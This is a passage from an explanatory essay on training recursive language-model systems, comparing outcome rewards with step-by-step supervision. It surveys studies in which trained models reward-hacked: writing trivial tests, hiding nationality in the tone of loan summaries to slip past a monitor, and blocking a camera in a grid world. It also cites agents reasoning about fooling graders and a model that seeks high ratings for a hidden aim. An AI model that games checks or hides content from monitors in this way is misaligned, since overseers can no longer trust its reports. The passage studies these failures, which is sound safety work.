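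In that case the optimum is very different. Dymetman applies the exponential factor to whole attempts and shows that, as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the starting model with its wrong attempts filtered out. Of all the starting model's attempts, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% use the human-like split and succeed, and 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% use the unfamiliar split and succeed. The unfamiliar split's share therefore approaches 0.08/0.62, or about 13%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the matching rule for a single step inside a longer run, which averages exp(reward/β) over the ways the starting model might continue instead of putting the average reward into the exponential.

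So the same starting figures can lead to 13% or to over 99.9%, depending on how much of the rest of the run the policy can improve. Real policies lie between the two, and Dymetman argues that limits on what a model can represent push it towards concentration. In a toy case with five possible answers, three of them right, one policy is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered starting model. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Once β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because the extra five points of accuracy count for more than the lost variety.

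In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying how training proceeds. They define a strategy as a group of attempts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. Under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of attempts, they prove that three common algorithms will probably concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per question. They also prove that a fixed penalty cannot rule this out, because the best strategy's share can get arbitrarily close to 100% if the gap in reward is large enough relative to β. In the archive example, the unfamiliar split gets more than 99% of the probability once β falls below about 0.03.

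*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same exponential formula that the penalty prevents collapse, since every option keeps some probability. The two results are compatible because that probability can be too small to matter in practice. With β at 0.02, the human-like split survives in only about one run in 2,400. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

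Training multiplies starting probabilities, so, as *SAGE* (2026) argues, it tends to neglect strategies that succeed but are rare at the start. If the unfamiliar split started at one in a million, even a β of 0.02 would raise its optimal share only to about 2%. A training run with four attempts per question would hardly ever sample the split, so there would be nothing to reward. Training is therefore most likely to drift towards splits that the starting model already produces occasionally.

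Huang and colleagues also found that concentration can damage performance. In their mathematics experiments with two model families, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply under all five standard training recipes. The experiments used single chains of reasoning rather than trees of calls, but they are a reason to doubt that whatever split becomes dominant during training will remain the best one.

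### Drift in splits, in meaning and in aims

The worked example shows one kind of drift, in decomposition, where the policy divides work differently from a human. Each message may still be plain English, and the policy may still be trying to answer the question. Some of this drift is welcome. If a model learns to sort letters by correspondent and the archivist agrees, on seeing it, that this works better than sorting by date, she endorses the model's decomposition even though she would not have written it herself.

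The meaning of messages can also change. A helper may write "certain" to mean "worth a second look" while the tree it belongs to still sorts letters by date exactly as the archivist would. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, gives a real example of parts whose names suggest more than their training supports. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, contains a network that seems to predict how the game will develop. But the developers trained all its networks together to win games and to agree with one another, so the predictions need not describe anything a person would recognise as a state of the game.

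A third kind of drift is in the policy's goal. Suppose the answer in the key for the training archives is nearly always that the company knew. A policy might learn to look for support for that answer, dividing the archive sensibly by date and quoting accurately from whichever letters fit. Its splits and language would be human, but its goal would no longer be to find out what happened.

This kind of drift can occur without outcome reward. In a December 2022 discussion published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano described training a planner on a human's evaluation of its plans, with other AI systems helping the human judge them. This is close to the approval row of the table. He named two main ways such training could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the model might seek high ratings only as a means to some long-term aim, which it would pursue once conditions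 changed. In the second case, every message during training might look just like a well-behaved model's.

Drift in decomposition can therefore occur without either of the others. A new way of sorting letters can earn more reward because it puts related evidence together, which requires no private vocabulary or new aim. A change in how the model handles archive questions also need not spread to everything else it does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can move one kind of behaviour towards higher reward while leaving older behaviour largely intact.

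The three kinds of drift may still encourage one another. An unfamiliar split creates subtasks for which ordinary language has no short name, so private terms become more useful to the nodes. If a reader can no longer follow the messages, a change of aim is also harder to notice. Each kind of drift needs a different test. A record of the calls shows how the policy divided the work. To find out what a message means, someone has to compare its effect on the next node with its effect on an outside reader. To find out what the policy pursues, one needs a situation in which the right answer and the high-scoring answer differ. Of the four conditions for the safety argument, drift in decomposition mainly threatens the known target, and drift in meaning threatens plain messages.

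### The case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that people should train systems on whether each step makes sense, not on how well the whole turns out. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which had no record of earlier successes but which engineers trusted because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Their essay allows a system to divide tasks on the fly, without a person designing every split, provided people can demonstrate or judge good ways of dividing them, because division is itself a task.

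The first argument for supervising steps instead of outcomes is that the most important questions often have no outcome to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a policy worked before updating a model. If people can break such a question into short steps that make sense separately, they can supervise the steps. The second argument is that a system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measure. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to get a good score, a capable enough system will do that.

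Ought also predicted that a system that begins with understandable parts could almost always be improved on a single measure by training the whole system on it. But this "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already beaten more structured ones. They hoped that a process-based system might be protected by a rule against changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader asked why the people running it would keep such a rule under strong pressure to improve the final result. The recent move from prompted to reward-trained recursive models supports the reader's doubt.

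The best reply to the essay is that results are easier to check than steps. A computer can test a program or compare an answer with a known one with almost no effort. To judge each step in the archivist's tree, someone would have to rate 2,211 pieces of text, and she might reject the unfamiliar split simply because she did not understand it. Similarly, an engineer can measure a chip's power use more easily than she can judge each design choice. Another of the essay's readers concluded that people might use their limited time better by specifying the outcome more carefully. The same reader doubted that complex systems built from understandable steps are easier to predict. Someone who knows the objective and environment a model was optimised for may foresee its failures better than someone who reads thousands of lines of code.

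This reply is strong where the check covers everything that matters. If a machine can verify a mathematical proof, how the model divided up the search makes little difference to whether the proof is correct. The reply is weaker where a correct result can come with harmful side effects, as in Yudkowsky's example of the Rubik's cube. It also does not address Ought's first argument, which is about questions whose answers nobody can check.

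Developers can train a recursive policy on archives where the answer is known, but a user would want it most for an archive where the answer is unknown. If the policy writes that the company knew about the bridge, she has no answer key to check this against. She can rely on the policy's record with other archives, which may or may not resemble hers, or she can follow the calls down to the letters and judge the reasoning herself. To judge the reasoning, she needs splits and messages she can understand, and a reward for the final answer preserves these only where they help the score.

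## Experiments that supervise each step

Researchers can reward understandable splits and messages directly by giving each step its own training signal. They have tried this since 2018 on algorithmic puzzles, whole novels, school mathematics and small tasks that give a model an incentive to cheat. In every experiment below, the trained policy did not decide how to divide the work, so the results show how models behave within a given structure, not which structure they would choose.

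### Copying a programmer's splits

Christiano and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the original proposal, with a programmer's rule in place of the human. One of their puzzles was to find the shortest route between two points, A and B, in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The rule works like this:

1. Check whether a link leads straight from A to B. If so, answer 1.
2. Otherwise, ask the model X for the first point on the route, and check that a link from A leads there.
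3. Ask X for the distance from that point to B, and add one.

The puzzle itself always supplies the correct answer to the simplest questions, such as whether a link exists. X answers all other questions without being given the true distance. It trains only on answers built from the puzzle's correct answers and its own earlier replies.

This can work only if the rule and X together are more accurate than X alone. In the shuffle puzzle they always were. The combined system was slightly less accurate on a hard problem than X was on the easier subproblems, because it needed several correct replies from X to produce one correct answer. But this drop in accuracy was small enough for X to keep improving as the puzzles grew from 8 elements to 64. Training took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning.

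All four conditions hold here, largely because the puzzles are simple. The training target is easy to work out: the answers the rule would give if it were applied recursively to every subquestion. X learns by imitation, so training also scores each answer on its merits. The combined system is stronger than X, and the messages consist of a few symbols with fixed meanings. A second network learned to write the subquestions, but only by copying the rule's.

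The rule contains a small search of the kind that worried Saunders. When it needs the first point on a route, it gets one suggestion from X and a second either from X or at random, and keeps the closer one. This search has little to exploit because it compares only two candidates, using a simple notion of distance.

### A fixed tree for summarising novels

Three years later, an OpenAI team that included Christiano used human judgments instead of the rule's, and novels instead of puzzles. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used versions of GPT-3 that could read 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The same model wrote the summary at every node, and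 its input also included summaries of earlier parts of the story.

People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model predicted people would prefer, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each node was a separate training episode with a node-local reward, a score given to one node for its own subtask, and no reward passed from one node to another.

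The raters compared each summary only with the text its node had received. Someone judging a summary one level up might read a dozen short summaries instead of a long stretch of the novel. Wu and colleagues estimated that without the tree, each piece of human feedback on a whole book would have cost over fifty times as much.

The system was tested on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries out of seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single stage, because mistakes made low in the tree carried through to the top.

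Some mistakes came from dividing the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the node that read only this passage reported a marriage proposal. A resentment that builds through many small details can be lost, because no single detail is important enough for a chapter summary. This is a mild form of Ought's worry about trees in which nobody sees everything.

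Training more of the tree did not clearly help. Models trained on only the first small branch of each book did about as well as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that full-tree training was difficult partly because each change to the model gave the upper nodes summaries unlike those they had trained on. Errors also compounded from level to level.

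The study supports one practical reason to prefer approval to imitation. On the lowest-level summaries, a smaller model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. People also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations.

The experiment fully met one of the four conditions, that steps be judged on their merits. It mostly met the condition that messages be plain, since raters rewarded good summaries and a reader could trace many facts down the tree to the original text. It only partly met the overseer condition, because a rater could read everything her node had read but could not tell what the nodes below had left out. The target was less clear than in the puzzles, because the model was maximising predicted approval.

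The model did not choose how to split each book into chunks, and moving the boundaries at random produced quite different summaries of the same book. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model that learned how to divide a book might avoid some of these problems, but they did not train one.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Unlike those two studies, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising steps with rewarding results. The experiments, done at DeepMind, used a 70-billion-parameter model and about 8,400 school mathematics problems. The model wrote a single chain of reasoning and made no subcalls.

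They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often the reasoning behind a right answer contained a mistake. One model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then reached the right answer by writing that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubling the number.

There were four sources of training signal:

- **Imitation** used complete solutions written by people.
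- **Final-answer reward** sampled many solutions, kept some with the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process.
- **A step scorer** learned from people who marked the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions.
- **An outcome scorer** learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right.

At test time, the system wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a scorer.

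| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then final-answer reward | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final-answer reward | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome scorer as reward | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
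| Imitation, then outcome scorer as reward | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step scorer as reward | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitation and final-answer reward gave about the same number of right answers, but final-answer reward left more mistakes in the reasoning. Apart from five examples in its prompt, the model trained only on final answers had never seen the human solutions, so the comparison suggests that rewarding answers does not produce sound steps by itself, not that it ruins sound steps a model already has. In the third row, which tests the second claim more directly, adding final-answer reward after imitation raised the rate of faulty steps only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

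The measurements were also noisy. The model with a 19.8% rate of faulty steps would have a rate of 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if only one rater had to.

Although the outcome scorer had learned only from final answers, its judgments matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. A reward derived from outcomes can therefore supervise steps. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

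Sounder steps may also help when nobody knows the answer. When the system could decline the 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the imitation-trained model's error rate fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error rate of the model trained on final answers fell only about threefold. This may be because a scorer can estimate confidence more accurately when the reasoning is reliable.

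Imitation met the condition about a known target, and the step scorer met the condition about merits, because training treated each step as its own episode. The people who labelled steps knew more than the model because they could see the correct solution, but they would not have that advantage on an unsolved problem. The rate of faulty steps is a rough test of whether text means what it appears to mean.

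### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Scoring every step does not stop a model from working towards later scores, because ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an early step credit for the rewards that follow it. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested what happens when training removes that credit.

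The experiments targeted reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designer wanted. Some hacks need only one step, such as flattering a rater. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because each step may look harmless, and an early step may weaken the checks on a later one.

At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

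rᵢ + the expected total of all later rewards.

MONA instead favours the action that maximises

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval).

The approval term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to. Training then adjusts the model's behaviour at that step using only that step's score, so any planning has to come from the overseer's foresight, much as it came from Hugh's in Christiano's 2014 proposal.

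Farquhar and colleagues proved that this objective gives the model no incentive at one step to control later states or rewards. They traced every route by which an action can affect the rewards used to train it. These routes run through all later steps under ordinary reinforcement learning but end at the current step under MONA. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer judging that step.

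The theorem concerns incentives and does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may still find a multi-step hack by chance, or have learned one in earlier training. A shorter horizon also does not always make a model less successful at reaching distant rewards. In one example, the first choice leads to rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and the second to −1, 10 and −100. Training that looks one step ahead picks the first choice, training that looks two steps ahead picks the second (9 against −9), and training that looks three steps ahead picks the first again. Farquhar and colleagues thought that finding a harmful strategy by chance was much less dangerous than searching for one.

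### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team compared the two methods in three environments. In the first two, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, with the same scores at each step. The methods differed only in whether rewards from the second step could also reinforce the first.

In the programming environment, the model reads a problem, writes ten tests, and then writes a solution. A second language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how well they cover the problem. The solution's score depends on the share of the model's own tests that it passes. Gemini already solved such problems well, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

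Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests. For a problem about removing repeated items from a list, it wrote only tests that supplied an empty list and expected one back, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that worked better. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

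The loan environment is closer to a tree of calls, because one call writes a message that the next one depends on. In the first step, the model summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the second, the model sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application. The experimenters set the correct answers so that nationality predicted them perfectly, while comparing income with expenses predicted only 70% of them. The reward is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

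With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote instead that she had very little disposable income. Switching nationalities greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the switch did not affect its score.

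This result is directly relevant to the fourth condition. A message between two calls carried content that a monitor did not detect, and a reward given after the message created the pressure to hide it. The archivist's helpers could hide content in the same way if they and their parent were both trained on the final answer.

The hiding did not require a penalty either. The team later found that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's score in one run, so the model received a higher reward for mentioning nationality openly. The result was almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality, so it learned the indirect method first. If so, removing a monitor from training does not ensure that messages stay plain.

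The third environment is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for any other move. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and be rewarded for each. Agents trained with MONA learned to push in a single box, while agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera.

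Here the team also varied how far into the future rewards counted during training and how accurate the approval was. Longer horizons made hacking more common. Noisy approval made fully short-sighted training less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without hacking.

MONA kept the condition about merits by design, and in the loan environment it preserved plain messages. It needed an overseer who could judge single steps, though not one who could recognise the multi-step hack. In the programming environment, for instance, a model could still, in a single step, write a program that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. Because MONA's target is approval at each step, its target lacks the clear description that Hubinger wanted from imitation.

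The first two experiments test MONA's short-sighted optimization better than its far-sighted approval. The score for a loan summary depended only on whether it mentioned nationality, not on whether it would help anyone make a decision. Gemini could presumably write useful summaries before training, but a model learning to divide an unfamiliar task would need much more guidance from its overseer.

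In early versions of the programming environment, the starting model rarely tried to cheat, so both methods learned safe behaviour. But the methods did not differ only in which behaviours they happened to sample. When the team started training in the grid from an agent that already blocked the camera, training with MONA removed that behaviour.

### When approval depends on results

An obvious way to get far-sighted approval is to try each action and observe the outcome. In the loan environment, the team gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval score. Because the copy never changed, the model being trained could not coordinate with its own future behaviour. But the model in training quickly learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

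Scoring a helper's report by whether a fixed parent then gives the right answer looks like step-by-step supervision, because each report gets its own score. In the loan environment, however, training with this score brought back the hidden messages that short-sighted training had prevented. Anyone designing rewards for a recursive policy could run into the same problem.

Farquhar and colleagues ranked six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

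1. The overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself.
2. She predicts how useful it will be if the model continues, without seeing what it does next.
3. She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a betting market.
4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result.
5. She lets the model finish it in a simulation and uses that result.
6. She waits for the model's real result, which brings back ordinary reinforcement learning.

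They expected the second method to suit many cases. The third has a less obvious weakness. Traders in a betting market might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, but have no reason to tell the overseer why. She would then approve a hack she did not understand.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test this range with the grid environment. Using the original team's released data, Heath confirmed the published finding that ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. This check did not repeat the neural-network training behind the finding.

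Heath then replaced the exact approval scores with learned ones. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath noted that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly used a single random seed.

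The experiment therefore does not show whether learned approval is safe or merely too weak a signal for the model to learn anything from. The overseer also had more information than MONA is meant to require, because one of her classifiers had learned to recognize hacking.

### The cost of staying within the overseer's understanding

MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer scores each action by exactly how well she would do if she took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a policy that perfectly maximises the immediate reward plus this score does at least as well as she would alone. The policy always takes the best next step, given how she would continue, even if she would never have thought of that step. This partly answers Saunders's doubt about finding better splits than humans use. The archivist may never have sorted letters by correspondent, but MONA could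 teach a model to do so if she recognised the advantage.

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves by her own judgment would probably have rejected it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 not to train current systems with MONA. They recommended better monitoring first, and expected MONA to matter more once systems could hide their hacks or prevent people from correcting them.

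Later evidence makes the problem look more urgent than it did then. MIRI's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that often cheat on automated tests and reason openly about fooling the grader, sometimes despite instructions not to. But some of this cheating, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, can take a single step, and MONA protects against that only if the person or model scoring the step detects it.

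In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model against an AI judge and, in one version, required it to present its answer as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than without this requirement and then fell faster, and the model eventually hacked the judge more severely. The requirement changed only the format and did not give each step its own reward, so the result is not evidence against supervising steps. The researchers thought the format took effort away from the reasoning, though they did not study the outputs in detail.

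In another version, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to hack this reward faster too, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Wu and colleagues had also used comparisons, but from people who could read each node's whole input.

To use MONA on a recursive policy, an overseer would have to rate each split before any helpers reported back. The archivist could approve of sorting letters by correspondent, but she would have little reason to approve of sorting them by length, postmark and opening words. The policy would therefore not learn the second split, even if that split led to the right answer more often.

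## Experiments that train only the model making the calls

A model can learn its own way of dividing work, without anyone approving the splits, if training rewards it for right answers. In the simplest version, only the root, the model making the calls, learns. Helpers answer their subtasks as usual. The training program treats their replies as information the root received, like search results, and never adjusts weights to make a particular helper's reply more or less likely.

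The helpers may be separate models. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learns to pass parts of mathematics problems to a pool of three larger models. Training the small model leaves the larger ones unchanged. Alternatively, the root and its helpers can share weights that are trained only on the root's text. The helpers then earn no reward of their own, but they change somewhat whenever the root does.

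### Why a fixed helper makes private codes harder to learn

Suppose the helpers are frozen, so their weights never change. When the root sends message *a*, its average success is the sum over all possible replies *r* of

h(*r* | *a*) × s(*a*, *r*).

Here h is the probability that the helper gives that reply, and s is how often the tree then reaches the right answer. Training can change which messages the root writes and how it uses the replies, but not h.

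The two sides therefore cannot invent a code together. A frozen helper would not start writing "certain" for any hint of a fault, as the helpers did in the earlier example. And because it learned from ordinary text, if the archivist starts writing "blue" when she means "look for faults in the bridge", it will look for something blue, and she will get less reward than for a plain request.

The root can still adapt to frozen helpers. If a helper says "certain" too readily, the root can learn to discount the word, and an outside reader who takes the reply literally will misjudge what the root does next. The root can also exploit associations the helper already has, as the model in the loan experiment did with a frozen copy of itself. Freezing the helpers doesn't affect the notes the root writes for its later turns, because the same trained model writes and reads them.

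The protection is weaker when the root and its helpers share weights. No update rewards a helper for understanding an odd message, but an update that makes the root more likely to write such messages may also change how the helpers respond to them.

### Copying a larger model, then learning from scores

Zhang and colleagues trained only the root because they thought a subcall was much like any other request to a language model. They thought the hard part was learning to handle the stored text and recognise when a subcall would help. RLM-Qwen3-8B learned to copy Qwen3-Coder's runs on a benchmark of questions about long documents, which was unrelated to the four tests the researchers used afterwards. On those tests, training improved the small model's scores by a median of 28%. The trained model was also more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

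In 16% of turns, Qwen3-Coder misused the command for giving a final answer, and in 13% it misused the command for returning a stored variable. A script corrected these errors in the examples before training.

RLM-Qwen3-8B is trained to imitate a known target, the edited behaviour of Qwen3-Coder. In the limit, this imitation would produce a tree of Qwen3-Coders instead of HCH's tree of people, so the result would be only as trustworthy as Qwen3-Coder.

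In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters to find and reproduce particular passages hidden in a long text. The training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two hidden passages each. Over 150 training steps, the model also got better at the task on texts it never saw in training, which had 512,000 to a million tokens and eight hidden passages each.

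This may be weak evidence about delegation. Two of the same researchers later trained a larger model on the same benchmark (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*). That model almost never made a subcall on that benchmark. It wrote code to search the text, and the same code worked on texts of any length.

### From short tasks to long ones

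For each of six kinds of task, the later study trained the model on short texts and tested it on texts 2 to 64 times longer. The main model was Qwen3-30B. The reward depended on the root's final answer, and training counted only the root's text, though the root and its helpers shared weights. Helpers could not delegate further.

The table gives scores on the long texts for models trained on a mixture of all six short tasks. The "plain" model read the whole text and made no calls. A perfect score is 1.

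| Task | Length compared with training | Recursive model, before → after | Plain model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hidden passages | 64× | 0.02 → 0.88 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Follow links in a network | 2–8× | 0.30 → 0.98 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| Answer questions on documents | 8× | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Label and count questions | 8× | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| List matching pairs of users | 4× | 0.18 → 0.75 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
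| Pick the best of many answers | 16× | 0.24 → 0.46 | 0.28 → 0.36 |

The test sets had only 20 to 115 questions each, and the researchers chose the best saved version of each model, so small differences mean little. The comparison on hidden passages is also unfair to the plain model, because those texts were far longer than its context window. The large gains on several other tasks are harder to dismiss.

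Subcalls mattered for some tasks and not others. A version that could write code but not make subcalls reached 0.84 on the network task after training. On labelling and counting, its score fell from 0.14 to 0, because no simple program can tell whether the answer to a question is a place or a person.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab attribute the gains to each call staying "locally in-distribution", meaning that it receives the kind of input the model can already handle, even when the whole task is new. One pair of runs on the labelling task illustrates this. In training, the root split a list of 787 questions into batches of 20, had helpers label each batch, and counted the labels, using 41 subcalls. In the test it did the same with 6,374 questions and 321 subcalls. A few replies used the label "country", which was not an allowed label, and the root detected this and counted them as "location".

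The same approach carried over to new subjects. One model trained on ranking tweets by criteria such as whether they implicitly accused a Gulf monarchy of playing both sides. In the test, it ranked conversations by whether an AI had insisted that a role it was playing was its real identity. In both cases, the root called one helper per document to get a relevance score, then sorted the results.

The model had help from its instructions, which told it to act as "an orchestrator, not a solver", give helpers clean inputs, and ask for short, structured replies. They also suggested about 20 prompts per batch. When the researchers removed this advice and trained again, the results were much the same except on hidden passages, where the model learned a method that failed on long texts. The remaining instructions still described the tools and recommended inspecting the text first.

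### Familiar splits and accurate helpers

To check whether the root was reusing what it had learned, the researchers compared its text in test runs with its text in training runs. Their main measure was a weighted Jaccard similarity. For each word or piece of code, take the smaller of its two counts and add these up, then divide by the sum of the larger counts:

similarity = Σ min(count₁, count₂) / Σ max(count₁, count₂).

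If one run uses "split" three times and "count" once, and another uses each twice, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The labelling runs above also scored about 0.6 across their whole text. For each long test run, the researchers found the three most similar training runs and compared their rewards. For the recursive model, runs with similar root behaviour generally had similar rewards.

Similar behaviour did not guarantee success in Pi, a coding agent whose training covered the helpers as well as the root. In one training run on the labelling task, Pi asked a helper to use a shell command to count the lines carrying each of two labels. The text did not label the lines, so the request made no sense. The helper reported 12 and 1, and Pi concluded that the first label was more common. That answer happened to be right and earned full reward. On a file eight times longer, Pi made the same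 two requests, got back 12 and 1 again, and gave the same answer, which was now wrong. The two runs had a similarity of 0.92. Such questions have only a few possible answers, so a worthless method will often earn reward by luck.

The researchers express the two requirements, a familiar split and helpers that still work, as a bound. If the highest possible reward is 1, average reward on the new tasks is at least

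1 − ε(train) − ε(root) − ε(execution).

The first error is how far the model fell short in training. The second is how differently the root behaves on the new tasks, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. The third is how much the reward for the same root behaviour changes when the code and helpers work on new material. With errors of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, the model's average reward on the new tasks is at least 0.87. The bound doesn't depend on whether a person would have chosen the split, so an incomprehensible split satisfies it too, provided the root keeps using it and the helpers can carry it out.

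The similarity measure has the same limit when used as evidence about safety. It suggests that someone who had inspected the training runs would recognise many of the splits on longer tasks, which makes the policy more predictable. But it compares the model only with itself, and measuring drift would require comparing the model's splits with ones that people write or endorse.

The check on the helpers is more useful for testing the condition about plain messages. Some benchmarks come with correct labels for individual items, which the reward for the final answer did not use. On the long labelling task, helpers were right 81.7% of the time before training and 83.7% after. When the subject changed from general questions to spam, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 87.3%. On ranking mathematics problems by technique, a related measure fell from 70.0 to 67.3. If the root and helpers had begun to use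 "location" in a private sense, the helpers' labels would probably have become less accurate by the benchmark's standard. However, the check covers only tasks with simple, known labels, and it cannot separate the effect of better questions from that of shared weights.

### The same reward, different habits

Training on the short tasks helped less on eight harder benchmarks, and it led one model to delegate less and another to delegate more. Qwen3-30B gained 7 points on average, while the share of its runs with any subcall fell from about 50% to 36%. On one benchmark of reasoning problems buried in filler, it stopped making subcalls and its score rose from 44.6 to 74.9. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B gained only 2.4 points, and its average number of subcalls rose from 87 to 214.

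Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab conclude that the behaviour reinforcement learning produces depends heavily on the starting model. This fits the theory that outcome reward multiplies the probabilities of behaviour the model already shows. It also means that nobody could have predicted from the reward alone how the trained policy would work.

### Training in invented worlds

To get the splits they wanted, the researchers used what they call surrogate harness training. A harness is the software around a model that controls what each call sees and which tools it can use. For each of the eight benchmarks, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separate example tasks and records of earlier runs. Opus proposed a short program for dividing the work, then built an artificial set of tasks that the program could solve.

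One set replaced a collection of 100,000 web pages with an invented encyclopedia of towns, people and works of art. A typical question asked for a musical work about a celestial event, written by a composer whose father worked with horses. The root had to find candidate pages, send them to helpers, follow the links between people and works, and check every clue.

In three of the eight sets, a program took the place of the helper models. It looked up the correct facts about whatever text the root had pasted in and returned them, with some deliberate errors to imitate a real model. In the invented encyclopedia, its judgments were wrong roughly 3% to 13% of the time, depending on how much text it received. The program is an extreme case of a fixed helper. A private code would serve no purpose with it because it answers from the pasted text by rule, though a root could still learn quirks of those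 rules.

The model then attempted the artificial tasks with the proposed program as a hint. The researchers kept about 8,000 root records that passed an automatic check and fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to imitate them, adding 1,465 helper records for one benchmark. They named the result RLM-27B. They also trained Qwen3.8-27B on the same artificial tasks using reinforcement learning without hints.

| Model | Average score on eight benchmarks | Runs with at least one subcall | Average root turns |
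|---|---|---|---|
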